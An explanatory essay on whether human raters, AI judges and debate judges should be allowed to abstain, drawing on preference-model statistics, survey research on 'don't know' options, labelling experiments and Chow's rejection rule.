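# Should Human Raters, AI Judges and Debate Judges Be Allowed to Abstain?

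## What an overseer does when it abstains

Developers train and test AI systems on judgements of their outputs. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, reads an output and returns a verdict, such as that the second answer is better, the solution is correct, or the first debater won. Overseers can't judge some cases, so the people who design the task have to decide beforehand whether to let them abstain. Without that option, guesses enter the data and look exactly like considered judgements. But allowing abstention may cause the hardest cases to drop out of the data, and it lets overseers withhold a verdict just to avoid risking a mistake.

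There are three kinds of overseer. A human rater might read two replies to a request for a cover letter and click on the better one. An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of AI systems. It might receive a maths problem, a reference solution and another model's attempt, and mark the attempt correct or incorrect. A debate judge, who may be a human or another model, picks the winner between two AI systems that argue for opposing answers to a question, such as whether a lease allows subletting. The designers of AI debate hope that the exchange lets the judge reach a right answer that it could not have found alone.

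Some of these verdicts become benchmark scores. Others inform release decisions, as when a developer holds a model back because an AI judge found too many harmful replies. Developers use many of them to train a reward model, which learns to predict which outputs overseers would prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward when developers train the AI system itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that verdicts on a small share of an agent's behaviour can shape the rest. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

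### Forced choice

A forced choice is a question format that gives the rater no way to withhold a verdict. A question with only two buttons, "A is better" and "B is better", is a forced choice. Adding an "equally good" button still leaves the choice forced, because "equally good" is also a verdict, and a rater who can't follow either answer has no honest option.

Pairwise preference data have often taken this form, partly for convenience. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare more easily than they score in some domains, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that comparisons map naturally onto probabilistic models of choice. The usual model, named Bradley–Terry after the statisticians who published it in 1952, gives each answer a hidden strength or reward $r$ and sets

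$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Developers then fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out: they look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The chance that A wins and the chance that B wins add up to one, which leaves no outcome for a rater who chose neither.

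Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a system on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same gap. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that every pair needs a clear winner. Developers commonly meet this requirement by discarding data. Llama 3's developers dropped pairs whose responses were similar, and Qwen2's had a reward model pick the most and least preferred of several responses. Discarding a rater's close verdict removes that comparison from the training set, much as if the rater had abstained.

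Chen and colleagues tested how including close pairs affects training. They sampled 32 machine translations of each sentence, scored them with an automatic metric, and took the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the nearest scores as a tied pair. Ordinary DPO did worse when they added the tied pairs, which supports the habit of discarding them. The damage went away when they replaced DPO's Bradley–Terry model with either of two older extensions that reserve some probability for a tie. Much of the damage therefore came from using a model that treated every near-tie as a clear win. It is less certain that ties declared by people would behave the same way. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of real human-annotated preference data with ties among its limitations.

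### Abstention and its neighbours

An overseer abstains when it withholds a verdict on a case it was asked to judge. A good test for telling an abstention from a verdict is whether the response could be wrong. "A is better" and "equally good" can both be wrong. An abstention may be lazy or unwise, but it can't be incorrect, because it makes no claim about the case.

Christiano and colleagues kept ties and abstentions apart. Their contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. For a tie the database held the label (½, ½), and the reward model's loss on that pair was

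$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(B \succ A),$$

which is smallest when both probabilities equal ½. A tie therefore pulls the two predicted rewards together. Pairs that a contractor could not compare never entered the database and had no effect on the rewards at all. Had the researchers filed "unable to compare" under ties, they would have taught the reward model that two clips were equally good when nobody had judged them so.

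Statisticians have not always made this distinction. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, one of the extensions that Chen and colleagues used, a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold $\alpha$, so A wins with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha)$. With $\alpha = \log 3$, two equally strong answers tie half the time. Ties in this model therefore depend on both how similar the answers are and how well the judge can tell them apart.

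Real ties look similarly mixed. On *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a public platform that ranks language models by crowdsourced votes, users compare two models' responses and may declare a draw. The usual rating formulas treat a draw as evidence that the models are equally able. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predict draws better than how close the two models' ratings are. Across four rating systems and three datasets, ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results, draws included, by a relative 1–3%. Some of these draws may be abstentions by users who had no separate way to abstain, but two models that both answer correctly would also draw.

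A midpoint rating, such as "neither agree nor disagree" or 3 out of 5, is a judgment that the case lies in the middle, but survey respondents often choose it when they have no opinion. For *Middle alternatives revisited*, a study of 3,113 people in Britain in spring 2008, interviewers asked each person about one of three obscure topics: the performance of the European Commission, nanotechnology, or genetically modified food. They then asked anyone who chose the "neither/nor" midpoint why they had chosen it. Between three quarters and nine-tenths of these people turned out to have no opinion.

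Embarrassment seems to be part of the cause. On the European Commission question, about 45% of those who hid a "don't know" in the midpoint called themselves fairly or very interested in politics, against about 30% of those who admitted it at once. In a second survey that October, printing a "don't know" option on the answer card raised open "don't know" answers to this question from 24% to 31% but left the midpoint's share at about 24%. The researchers had picked topics on which many people would have no view, so the proportions will not carry over to familiar subjects, let alone to the rating of AI outputs. The motive may well apply to paid raters too, since people hired for their competence also have a reason to look as if they know.

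Fact-checking tasks often include verdicts that take no side. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studies AI judges on a dataset whose labels are "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence". For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence generally refutes the claim for healthy people but includes a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. The dataset labels this claim "conflicting evidence", but a panel of AI judges returned "refuted". When a form lists "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence", both are verdicts, because each describes the evidence and can be wrong. A rater who thinks the same thing but whose form lacks those labels can only abstain or guess. Whether a response is an abstention therefore depends on the permitted verdicts as well as the overseer's state of mind.

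A skipped item is one that the overseer never considered, perhaps because the shift ended or the page failed to load. Skipped items and abstentions both leave a blank, so a careful record needs a separate code for each. A reported probability, such as "70% that A is better", is a graded verdict, and someone can check over many cases whether answers given 70% win about 70% of the time. It becomes an abstention only when someone sets a cut-off and withholds every verdict below it. Escalation means passing an abstained case to another overseer, usually a stronger or more expensive one. Xu similarly keeps escalation apart from the verdict. A separate controller may withhold the AI judge's verdict, and the application that uses the judge then decides whether to ask a human, search for more evidence or defer.

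### Five reasons for withholding

An overseer may abstain because evidence is missing or because it conflicts. If a rater has to check a quotation without access to the book, getting the book would settle the question. When the evidence conflicts, more evidence of the same kind may not settle it. Xu makes this distinction central, arguing that better retrieval can fix a verdict that lacked evidence but not one that ignored half of the evidence already available.

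The overseer may also lack the expertise. A rater who doesn't know Portuguese cannot compare two Portuguese poems, although a translator could do it quickly. Or the question may have several defensible answers, in which case a more expert overseer would understand the difficulty better but be no closer to a single verdict. Finally, the overseer may be unwilling to do the work. Survey researchers use the term "satisficing" for giving an answer that looks acceptable to avoid the mental effort of a considered one, and "cannot judge" is often the easiest acceptable answer on the form.

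Each reason calls for a different response: a document, a ruling on which source to trust, a specialist, a clearer question, or better supervision of the overseer. A single "cannot judge" button doesn't distinguish between the reasons. Overseers can be asked to give theirs, but the answers may be unreliable, at least from models. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models label each refusal to answer a question as due either to a flaw in the question or to the model's own limits. The first label calls for clarification from the user and the second for a search engine or another tool. On questions that demand factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 at recognising flawed questions and 29 at recognising its own limits, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. These models were answering questions, and a model that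 judges another's answer may do better or worse, but stated reasons for abstaining still need checking.

### Two right answers to one medical question

Suppose a user asks, "My blood sugar was 7.5 mmol/L. Is that normal?" Answer A warns that the value is in the diabetic range and recommends seeing a doctor. Answer B says it is normal. A is right if the user had fasted overnight, because the diabetic range then starts at 7.0. B is right if the user had eaten two hours earlier, because values below 7.8 then count as normal. The user did not say when they took the measurement, and a rater has to pick the better answer.

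| Response | What it claims | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "A is better" | A serves this user better | Verdict, right only if the user was fasting |
| "Equally good" | Nothing separates A from B | Verdict, wrong under both readings |
| "The evidence conflicts" | Medical sources disagree | Verdict, wrong: they agree on both limits |
| "Not enough information" | The question omits a deciding fact | Verdict if the form lists it, and right |
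| "Each is defensible" | Each answer is right under some reading | Verdict if the form lists it, and right |
| "50% for A" | A and B are equally likely to be the better answer | Probability; a cut-off may turn it into an abstention |
| "I cannot judge this" | Nothing about the answers | Abstention |

The tie doesn't show that one of these answers is badly wrong for any given user, or that a third answer, which asked when the measurement took place, would beat both. Two identical answers would get the same label. One could still defend the tie, because the reward model is given only the question, and an even split would predict users' preferences well if half of all such users had fasted.

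The reason for an abstention determines who can help. A layperson who abstains because they don't know the limits can escalate the case to a doctor. If a doctor who knows both limits abstains, only the user or the person who wrote the rating instructions can help.

### Rating indeterminacy

The blood-sugar case is an example of what Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call rating indeterminacy. A single rater may regard more than one rating as correct, because context is missing or because a word such as "toxic" or "helpful" has no exact definition. In ordinary disagreement, each rater has one answer in mind and the answers clash. The paper examines how developers choose AI judges. Developers usually collect several human ratings per item, reduce them to one label, and prefer the AI judge that matches the labels most often.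 Raters are allowed only one rating per item, even when they find two reasonable.

Forcing raters to choose one rating destroys information. Suppose that, of 100 raters who look at a comment, 40 consider it toxic, 30 consider it not toxic, and 30 find both ratings reasonable. If the last group splits evenly when it has to choose, 55 raters click "toxic". A second comment that 55 raters consider toxic and 45 consider not toxic would get the same recorded result. Yet 70 raters would accept "toxic" for the first comment and only 55 for the second, so a website that removed whatever at least 60% of raters could reasonably call toxic would delete only the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the options make clear what raters should do when several ratings seem right, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same forced-choice data.

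They collect response sets instead, in which raters tick every rating they find reasonable. Whoever uses the data can then decide how to treat the overlap, and the right treatment may well differ between a content filter and a survey of how common toxicity is. Where possible, they recommend a simpler fix, a "maybe" or "tie" option with an exact instruction to choose it when both ratings are reasonable. With that instruction, "maybe" is a verdict that both ratings are reasonable. Without it, some raters who don't know would also choose "maybe", as survey respondents do with midpoints.

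The experiments covered 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. Guerdan and colleagues report that AI judges chosen by the standard forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets at filtering content or estimating how common a property was. An earlier version of the study, with eight models, traced the problem to differences in how judges choose between labels when more than one seems acceptable. Of the 45 raters above who clicked "not toxic", one third (15) would also have accepted "toxic". For AI judges who rated the fluency of summaries, the equivalent share ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the model. Two judges' labels can therefore match or differ regardless of whether they hold the same view of a text.

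The 31% should be read with caution, because the existing datasets held only forced-choice ratings from humans. Guerdan and colleagues had to reconstruct the human response sets under a range of assumptions about that share. When they assumed a low value, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets, and a clear gap appeared only at about 0.2 to 0.3. In their simulations, collecting both kinds of rating on only 100 items recovered most of the benefit. Ticking every reasonable option may take raters more thought, and a rater who cannot understand the item at all still needs a way to abstain.

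### Coverage and accepted error rate

Two numbers describe an overseer that may abstain. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, or one minus the abstention rate. The accepted error rate is the share of wrong verdicts among the cases on which it gave one. Take a human rater who receives 1,000 comparisons of two answers, abstains on 200 and decides 800. Specialists later establish the right verdict for those 800 and find 16 mistakes. Then

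$$\text{coverage} = \frac{800}{1000} = 80\%, \qquad \text{accepted error rate} = \frac{16}{800} = 2\%.$$

The accepted error rate and coverage are each hard to interpret alone. A rater who decided only the ten most obvious of the 1,000 comparisons could have an accepted error rate of zero with coverage of only 1%. The denominator of the error rate also matters. Dividing 16 mistakes by all 1,000 comparisons would give 1.6%, but this counts every abstention as a correct verdict.

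Both numbers also depend on what counts as a verdict. If 150 of the 800 verdicts were ties, coverage would remain 80%, because a tie is a verdict. In fact-checking, however, Xu includes in coverage only the claims that a system marks as supported or refuted. An AI judge that answered "conflicting" on 150 of 1,000 claims, took a side on 650 and abstained on 200 would have a coverage of 65% by that rule. If the rater's 200 abstained comparisons are escalated to a specialist who decides 150 of them, the rater and the specialist together cover 95%, while the rater's own coverage stays at 80%. Their combined accepted error rate depends partly on how many of those 150 the specialist gets wrong, which can't be inferred from the rater's 2%.

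## Whether a "don't know" option makes human answers better

A forced choice makes everyone give an answer, including people who have no opinion. Survey researchers faced this problem decades before anyone trained AI systems on human ratings, and they have run far more experiments on it. They disagree about whether a "don't know" option removes guesses by people with no opinion or real opinions that some people would rather not work out.

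### Two accounts of "don't know"

The case for a "don't know" option goes back to a 1964 essay by the political scientist Philip Converse. He used interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions over several years. On one abstract question about government and private enterprise, many people's answers changed between interviews almost as if at random. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion and had made one up for the interviewer. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

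The argument for offering a "don't know" option assumes that some people have no opinion on a question, that they feel pressed to give one when the question offers only substantive answers, because admitting ignorance is awkward, and that their answers carry almost no information because they are chosen by chance. If so, these people will choose "don't know" when they can, and the remaining substantive answers should be more stable when the interviewer repeats the question, depend more on the question's content, and lie further from the 50–50 split expected from chance.

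The psychologist Jon Krosnick gave the opposing account in 1991, based on the effort of answering. In *Position*, which introduces AI developers to survey research, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) describe four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, combining the results into an answer, and matching that answer to the options on the form. Krosnick assumes that most people have an opinion or could form one by going through these steps, but that the steps are tiring and "don't know" is an acceptable way to avoid them. Some people will therefore satisfice, choosing "don't know" to save effort, and they should do so most when the question is hard and their ability and motivation are low. On this account, the option reduces the number of usable answers without improving the rest.

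Both accounts predict more abstentions when the form offers the option, especially from people who know little, so counting abstentions can't show which account is right. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they compared ordinary questions with filter questions, which first ask whether the person has an opinion. Many people were "floaters", who gave an opinion on the ordinary question but said "don't know" when offered the option. According to *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024), Schuman and Presser called the floaters' understanding "rudimentary". Deciding between the accounts requires looking at how floaters answer when "don't know" isn't offered.

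### Nine experiments from around 1990

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues tested whether a no-opinion option improves answers in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), which reports nine experiments from three household surveys. In one survey, interviewers described a programme to prevent oil spills, named the price the household would have to pay, and asked for a vote for or against. Offering a no-opinion option raised abstentions from 4.7% to 17.2% in that survey and from 6% to 29% in the third.

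People chose "don't know" more often if they had little education, voted by secret ballot rather than answering aloud, or put little effort into their answers. They also chose it more often on questions late in the interview. Krosnick and colleagues read this pattern as satisficing, though parts of it also fit Converse's explanation. People with less schooling may know less about the topic, and a secret ballot makes it easier to admit ignorance. The effects of late questions and low effort are harder to explain his way, because someone who is tired or making little effort can still have an opinion about oil spills.

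Krosnick and colleagues then tested the quality of the answers in two ways. They checked whether answers were consistent over time, because people who invent an answer should often invent a different one later. They also varied the price of the oil-spill programme. Support should fall as the programme becomes more expensive if people think about the question, but not if they answer at random. Leaving out the no-opinion option made the answers no worse on either test.

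A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Krosnick and colleagues therefore simulated the guessing that Converse's account implies. Among people who had the "don't know" option, they replaced each abstention with a random answer. Real forced-choice answers can then be compared with these simulated data, which show what to expect if every abstainer had no opinion and guessed when forced.

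The benchmark tests the extreme case, in which all abstainers guess. A milder version of Converse's account, in which only some of them do, is much harder to detect. Suppose 70% of those who answer support the programme at a low price and 30% at a high price, a drop of 40 points. Removing the option brings in another 12.5% of the sample (17.2% minus 4.7%), who then give about 13% of all verdicts. If they all choose at random, support becomes about 67% at the low price and 33% at the high price, and the drop shrinks to 35 points. A study would need about 10,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If only a third of them choose at random, the drop shrinks by less than two points, which an ordinary survey would almost certainly miss.

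The same holds for consistency. If people with opinions repeat their answer 90% of the time and guessers repeat theirs half the time, overall consistency falls from 90% to about 85% when 13% of respondents are guessers. Null results in these tests therefore count against the idea that forced choice ruins survey data, but they don't rule out a modest amount of guessing. They are also averages, so guessing could be common in one group and almost absent in the rest.

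These results still strongly influenced practice. According to Elkjær and Wlezien, the conventional wisdom since 2002 has been that a "don't know" option mainly invites people to satisfice. The General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, omits the option from attitude questions that people answer without an interviewer and lets them skip a question instead.

### The same question online

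Elkjær and Wlezien reopened the issue with an experiment on 4,810 American adults, whom they recruited from an online panel in late 2022. The sample matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity but was not randomly drawn. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed a policy on each of eight issues: abortion, border security, a capital gains tax cut, the estate tax, infrastructure, the minimum wage, military service by transgender people and vaccine mandates. A random half also saw a "don't know" option below the two answers. The researchers told both halves before they began that they could skip any question.

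The half without a "don't know" option skipped only 10 times in 19,240 answers, while the half with it abstained 2,868 times, or 15%. People abstained most on the obscure tax questions, at 38.5% for the estate tax and 20% for capital gains, compared with roughly 6–13% on the other issues.

*Public opinion without opinions?* (van de Maat, 2019) compares three Dutch experiments in which people also skipped questions less often than they chose "don't know". Between 9% and 14% of answers were "don't know" when the form listed it, but only 1–2% were skipped when skipping was the only way to avoid answering. Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* reports that people skip questions much less online than when they speak to an interviewer. A rating form that merely allows blanks is therefore close to a forced choice in practice, so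 designers who want abstentions need to include a "don't know" button.

People who were offered a "don't know" option and still chose to answer were surer of their answers than people who weren't offered one, by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The effect was smallest on the minimum wage (0.07) and largest on the estate tax (0.6), where average sureness rose from 3.0 to 3.39 on a four-point scale. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as evidence for Converse's view, since the theory of satisficing gives no clear reason to expect it. The result shows that the option removed people who would have felt unsure, but feeling unsure is different from having no opinion. Someone with a weak preference might also be the first to choose "don't know" to save effort.

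The balance of opinion is a more direct test, because random answers should pull it towards 50–50. Among people who gave an opinion, the "don't know" option moved the balance away from 50–50 by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Average support for the policies among all respondents fell from 67.3% to 58.8%, but mostly because abstainers still count in the denominator. Of the eight issues, only vaccine mandates showed a statistically significant shift (3 points), and one such result in eight tests is not very surprising.

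On some issues, the shifts were larger among people who knew little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien measured political knowledge with five factual questions, and the least informed group, 18% of the sample, answered at most one correctly. In this group, the "don't know" option moved the balance by 5.6 points on the infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax. The best-informed group hardly moved on these issues. On infrastructure and abortion, the question format changed which of the two groups appeared more supportive. But poorly informed people showed no shift in the expected direction on capital gains, border security or vaccine mandates, perhaps because they satisficed or relied on a rule of thumb.

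In Van de Maat's experiments, listing a "don't know" option also changed the overall results little. The average position on income differences, for instance, was 5.3 in one panel with the option listed and 5.0 when people could only skip. Van de Maat concluded that the missing opinions were probably much like the others. This agrees with Elkjær and Wlezien's overall result, but answers among the least informed could still have shifted without much effect on the overall average.

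### How both accounts can be right

Late in their survey, Elkjær and Wlezien asked people about three of the issues again in the other format. One person who had first said "don't know" about the estate tax, and now had to choose, wrote, "I have absolutely no idea if it should be kept in place or eliminated". This person fits Converse's description of respondents who have no real opinion on an issue. Elkjær and Wlezien's data allow a rough estimate of how many abstainers are in the same position.

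Let $m$ be the share who back the more popular side among people who answer when they could abstain. Let $d$ be the share who abstain when they can, and $q$ the share of these abstainers who would toss a coin under forced choice. Assume that the other abstainers do have opinions, and that these are divided in the same way as everyone else's. Forced-choice support is then

$$c = (1-d)\,m + d\left[(1-q)\,m + \tfrac{q}{2}\right] = m - dq\left(m-\tfrac12\right).$$

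A survey experiment measures $c$, $m$ and $d$, leaving only $q$ to solve for. Using the same assumption, Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of would-be abstainers guessed across the eight issues. The figure was 73% among poorly informed people and 4% among the well informed. Multiplying these figures by each group's abstention rate gives the share of the group whose guesses the option removes.

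| For every 100 questions put to | Abstentions when allowed | Of these, guesses removed | Of these, opinions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15 | about 6 | about 9 |
| Poorly informed people | 22.5 | about 16 | about 6 |
| Well-informed people | 10.7 | fewer than 1 | about 10 |

The "don't know" option worked roughly as Converse would expect for people who knew little and as Krosnick would expect for people who knew a lot. Over the whole sample, it removed about three real opinions for every two guesses. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that researchers who want only the overall balance of opinion on a familiar issue can leave the option out and keep the larger sample. The option is more useful for an obscure issue, particularly when researchers want to compare groups that differ in knowledge.

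The estimates depend heavily on the assumption that people either hold a typical opinion or guess at 50/50 odds. The estate tax results don't fit this assumption well. When poorly informed people were offered a "don't know" option, 56% chose it, and 61% of those who answered wanted to eliminate the tax. Even if everyone who abstained had guessed at 50/50 odds under forced choice, support for elimination should have fallen only to about 55%, but it fell almost to 50%. Sampling error could explain the difference, but people without a firm view may also have leaned towards keeping the tax. Guesses that lean one way do more harm than random ones because they don't cancel out as the sample grows.

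Elkjær and Wlezien's questions had only two answers, so any guess had to be one of the two. On a form with a midpoint, some people without an opinion would choose the midpoint instead, as *Middle alternatives revisited* found in Britain. Removing "don't know" from a five-point scale may therefore add false neutral answers, rather than pull the result towards 50–50 as it can in a two-way vote.

### From respondents to raters

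Much rating work meets Krosnick's conditions for satisficing. Raters judge similar items for long periods, and Eckman and colleagues suspect that bored or tired raters will take more shortcuts, including answering "don't know". They cite an experiment in which raters flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on, although its design could not show why. Many comparisons of AI outputs are also hard. A rater alone at a screen is in a situation closer to answering by secret ballot than in a spoken interview.

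Human raters also face the pressure that Converse described. According to Eckman and colleagues, many rating tasks offer no "don't know" or "skip" option, though the rating screen for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, did offer one.

Unlike survey respondents, who report their own views, raters usually judge something outside themselves, and often one verdict is correct. A rater who doubts a quotation can look it up, whereas a survey respondent with no opinion on the estate tax can only think harder. Krosnick's worry is therefore more serious for some rating tasks, because an abstention may replace ten minutes of useful checking. When one verdict is correct, developers can also measure the quality of verdicts directly by comparing them with known answers, while survey researchers have to rely on signs such as consistency.

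Raters are also paid and checked. Eckman and colleagues report that many language tasks admit only workers who pass a quiz or do well on seeded items, which have known answers and are mixed in with the ordinary work. These checks make careless guessing riskier than it is in a survey. They could also make abstention attractive to a rater who knows the answer but fears an error, depending on how the employer treats and pays for abstentions. Survey respondents sometimes learn to answer "no" when "yes" brings follow-up questions. Similarly, tired raters will probably guess if they must write a reason only when they abstain, and abstain if they must write one only when they give a verdict.

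Polls and reward models also use data for different purposes. A pollster wants to know how many people support a policy, and guesses in opposite directions partly cancel out. A reward model has to learn which features of an output earn a good rating, and each guess attaches an arbitrary label to a particular output. So if forced choice leaves the overall balance of labels unchanged, that is weak evidence that it has done no harm.

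Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with a reward lead of 2 wins about 88% of comparisons. If one verdict in ten is a coin toss, it wins about 84%, and a reward model that fits the lower figure infers a lead of about 1.7. Guesses probably cluster in subjects that the raters don't know, so they distort some comparisons more than others. Suppose that a new model truly beats an old one in 80% of comparisons about both cooking and contract law, but raters guess on 40% of the legal ones. The recorded win rate for law would be 68%, and the developers might wrongly conclude that the new model had improved less at law. The false gaps between knowledge groups in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey had the same cause.

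### Experiments with "unsure" buttons

Researchers have run few experiments in which only some raters can abstain. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) describes the one closest to the survey experiments, a study of how the structure of a hate-speech task affects the labels. Eckman and colleagues report that the half of raters who had a "don't know" option used it less than 3% of the time, and that the overall distribution of labels did not change. They tentatively conclude that such options give helpful information and do not encourage satisficing in labelling.

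Raters rarely used the option, which suggests that they didn't use it en masse to avoid work, at least in that task. We can learn much less from the unchanged distribution, because Krosnick's account also predicts that the balance will stay the same when satisficers leave, and so few abstentions could hardly have changed it anyway. The raters may have abstained so rarely because they could read each tweet in full and had a view on it. Abstention could be far more common when raters compare two long answers about tax law, as the 38.5% abstention rate on the estate tax question suggests.

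Other studies give every rater a "don't know" option and look at where they use it. Eckman and colleagues describe one in which raters labeled the relations between things named in a text and could flag a label as uncertain. Raters flagged more labels in some genres than in others, and a model trained on their labels also did poorly in those genres. The flags therefore gave information about difficulty that the labels alone would not have given.

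Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, found something similar with handwritten digits. They paid 480 people to look at about 70 images each and to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. On average, 14% of the people who saw an ordinary image chose "unsure" at least once, compared with 42% for images that a model had generated to be ambiguous. People who chose "unsure" only to save effort would have had little reason to choose it more often on the ambiguous images. Pavlovic and colleagues state that an "unsure" option does not encourage satisficing, but they had no comparison group without the option. They also excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks, so their result applies to people who were already paying attention.

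Their format also lets people give a partial answer. Someone who is unsure about 1 and 7 but says "no" to the other eight digits has ruled out most of the possibilities, which a single "I cannot judge" button would not record. Pavlovic and colleagues turned each person's answers into probabilities. With "yes" worth 1 and "unsure" worth 0.5, a "yes" for 7 and an "unsure" for 1 become two thirds and one third. They then averaged these probabilities over the people who saw the image. Models trained on the averages matched human uncertainty on disputed images much better than models trained only on the majority label. Counting "unsure" as a full "yes" worked about as well, so the gain came mostly from recording every digit that people considered possible.

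### Using abstentions as a sign of difficulty

Developers can use an abstention even when it contains no verdict. In *Producing knowledge by admitting ignorance* (Torre, Nakayama and colleagues, 2019), 94 volunteers looked at 31 photographs of a polluted canal in Brooklyn and had five seconds per photograph to say whether the marked object threatened the environment. They chose "I don't know" in 10.6% of cases and ran out of time in another 13.6%, which the researchers recorded separately.

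Torre and colleagues then simulated a system that collects votes on an image until people agree sufficiently. It measures disagreement by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of votes for option $i$. They divided the result by its maximum, so that 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. Suppose that three people vote "threat" and three choose "I don't know". If the system ignores the abstentions, the entropy is 0 and it stops collecting votes. If it treats "I don't know" as a third option, the entropy is 0.63, and a system with a limit of 0.5 keeps asking. The majority of the substantive votes still decides the final label.

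When the limit was below 0.5, counting the abstentions this way made the final labels more accurate but left more images unfinished. Above 0.5, it made the labels less accurate. The benefit therefore depends on a strict rule and on having more volunteers available. The researchers also used only images on which their whole team agreed, so the images were easier in that respect than much real work.

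Torre and colleagues also wanted to know what would happen without the option, but they had no group that was forced to choose, so they replaced each "I don't know" with a random vote. Krosnick and colleagues had also used random votes, but as a benchmark for real forced-choice answers. Using them in place of real answers assumes that Converse was right about everyone who abstains, and that they would all have answered at random. If some of the volunteers would have recognised an oil spill after a little more thought, real forced choice would have done better than the simulation.

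Cost is a further consideration, since an abstention uses up a rater's time without producing a label. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, worked out when it is worth the money. In their model, several workers label an item and the majority wins. Workers differ in ability, meaning their chance of being right, and the average ability is $\mu$. Leaving constants aside, the number of workers needed for a reliable majority grows as

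$$\frac{1}{(2\mu-1)^2} \quad\text{without the option, and as}\quad \frac{1}{\eta\,(2T-1)^2}$$

if only workers with ability of at least $T$ give a label, where $\eta$ is the share of workers who qualify. With an average ability of 0.6, the first expression equals 25. If 20% of workers have an ability of at least 0.8, the second is about 14, even though the employer also pays the 80% who abstain. If only 10% are that good, it rises to about 28 and the option wastes money. Ding and Zhou assume that abstentions earn the same pay as labels, because workers who earned nothing for "unsure" would prefer to guess.

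In practice, employers cannot see ability and have to rely on workers' own confidence. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* cites earlier experiments in which an "unsure" option improved the labels. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which reviews research on annotators, says that their confidence is usually reliable but that unskilled annotators tend to overestimate themselves. If so, some of the workers whose labels most need removing will not use the option. Ding and Zhou's model also treats all items as equally hard, so it cannot show what happens when abstentions are concentrated on the hardest ones.

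### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Developers would do well to test an "unsure" button on their own form, because small design changes can affect the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), splitting a hate-speech task over two screens changed the labels, and models trained on the two-screen labels performed better. A result from human raters also may not hold for AI judges. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven language models on 3,000 tweets and found that their labels varied more with task design than human labels did across five versions of a form.

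Rating tasks allow a cleaner test than political surveys because some items have known answers. A developer could let raters abstain on such items, then ask them again about the ones they skipped, this time without the option to abstain. Elkjær and Wlezien's second round worked in much the same way, but answers about the estate tax couldn't be marked right or wrong. With two options, raters who are only guessing should get about half of the repeated items right. If they get 75% right, and raters who know an answer always give it correctly, then they knew the answer in half of the abstentions and would have been guessing in the rest. None of the labelling experiments described here repeated the skipped items this way, so developers can see how often raters abstain but not how often those raters knew the answer.

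## When withholding a verdict is the right choice

An overseer that knows it has a 70% chance of being right still has to decide whether that is enough to give a verdict. The answer depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do and on what happens to the case if the overseer abstains. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this decision in 1970.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. An overseer whose chance of being right is $p$ expects to pay $1-p$ for answering. It should answer when that is no more than the cost of abstaining:

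$$1-p \le c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p \ge 1-c.$$

For a choice between answers A and B, let $q$ be the chance that A is better, and let $c$ be the penalty for abstaining as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong verdict. The overseer picks A if $q$ is at least $1-c$, picks B if $q$ is at most $c$, and abstains in between. With $c = 0.2$, it abstains when $q$ is between 20% and 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the overseer only needs to know which of these three ranges $q$ falls in, not its exact value. For example, 88% and 96% lead to the same verdict. Once $c$ reaches 0.5, the overseer has no reason to abstain, because the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

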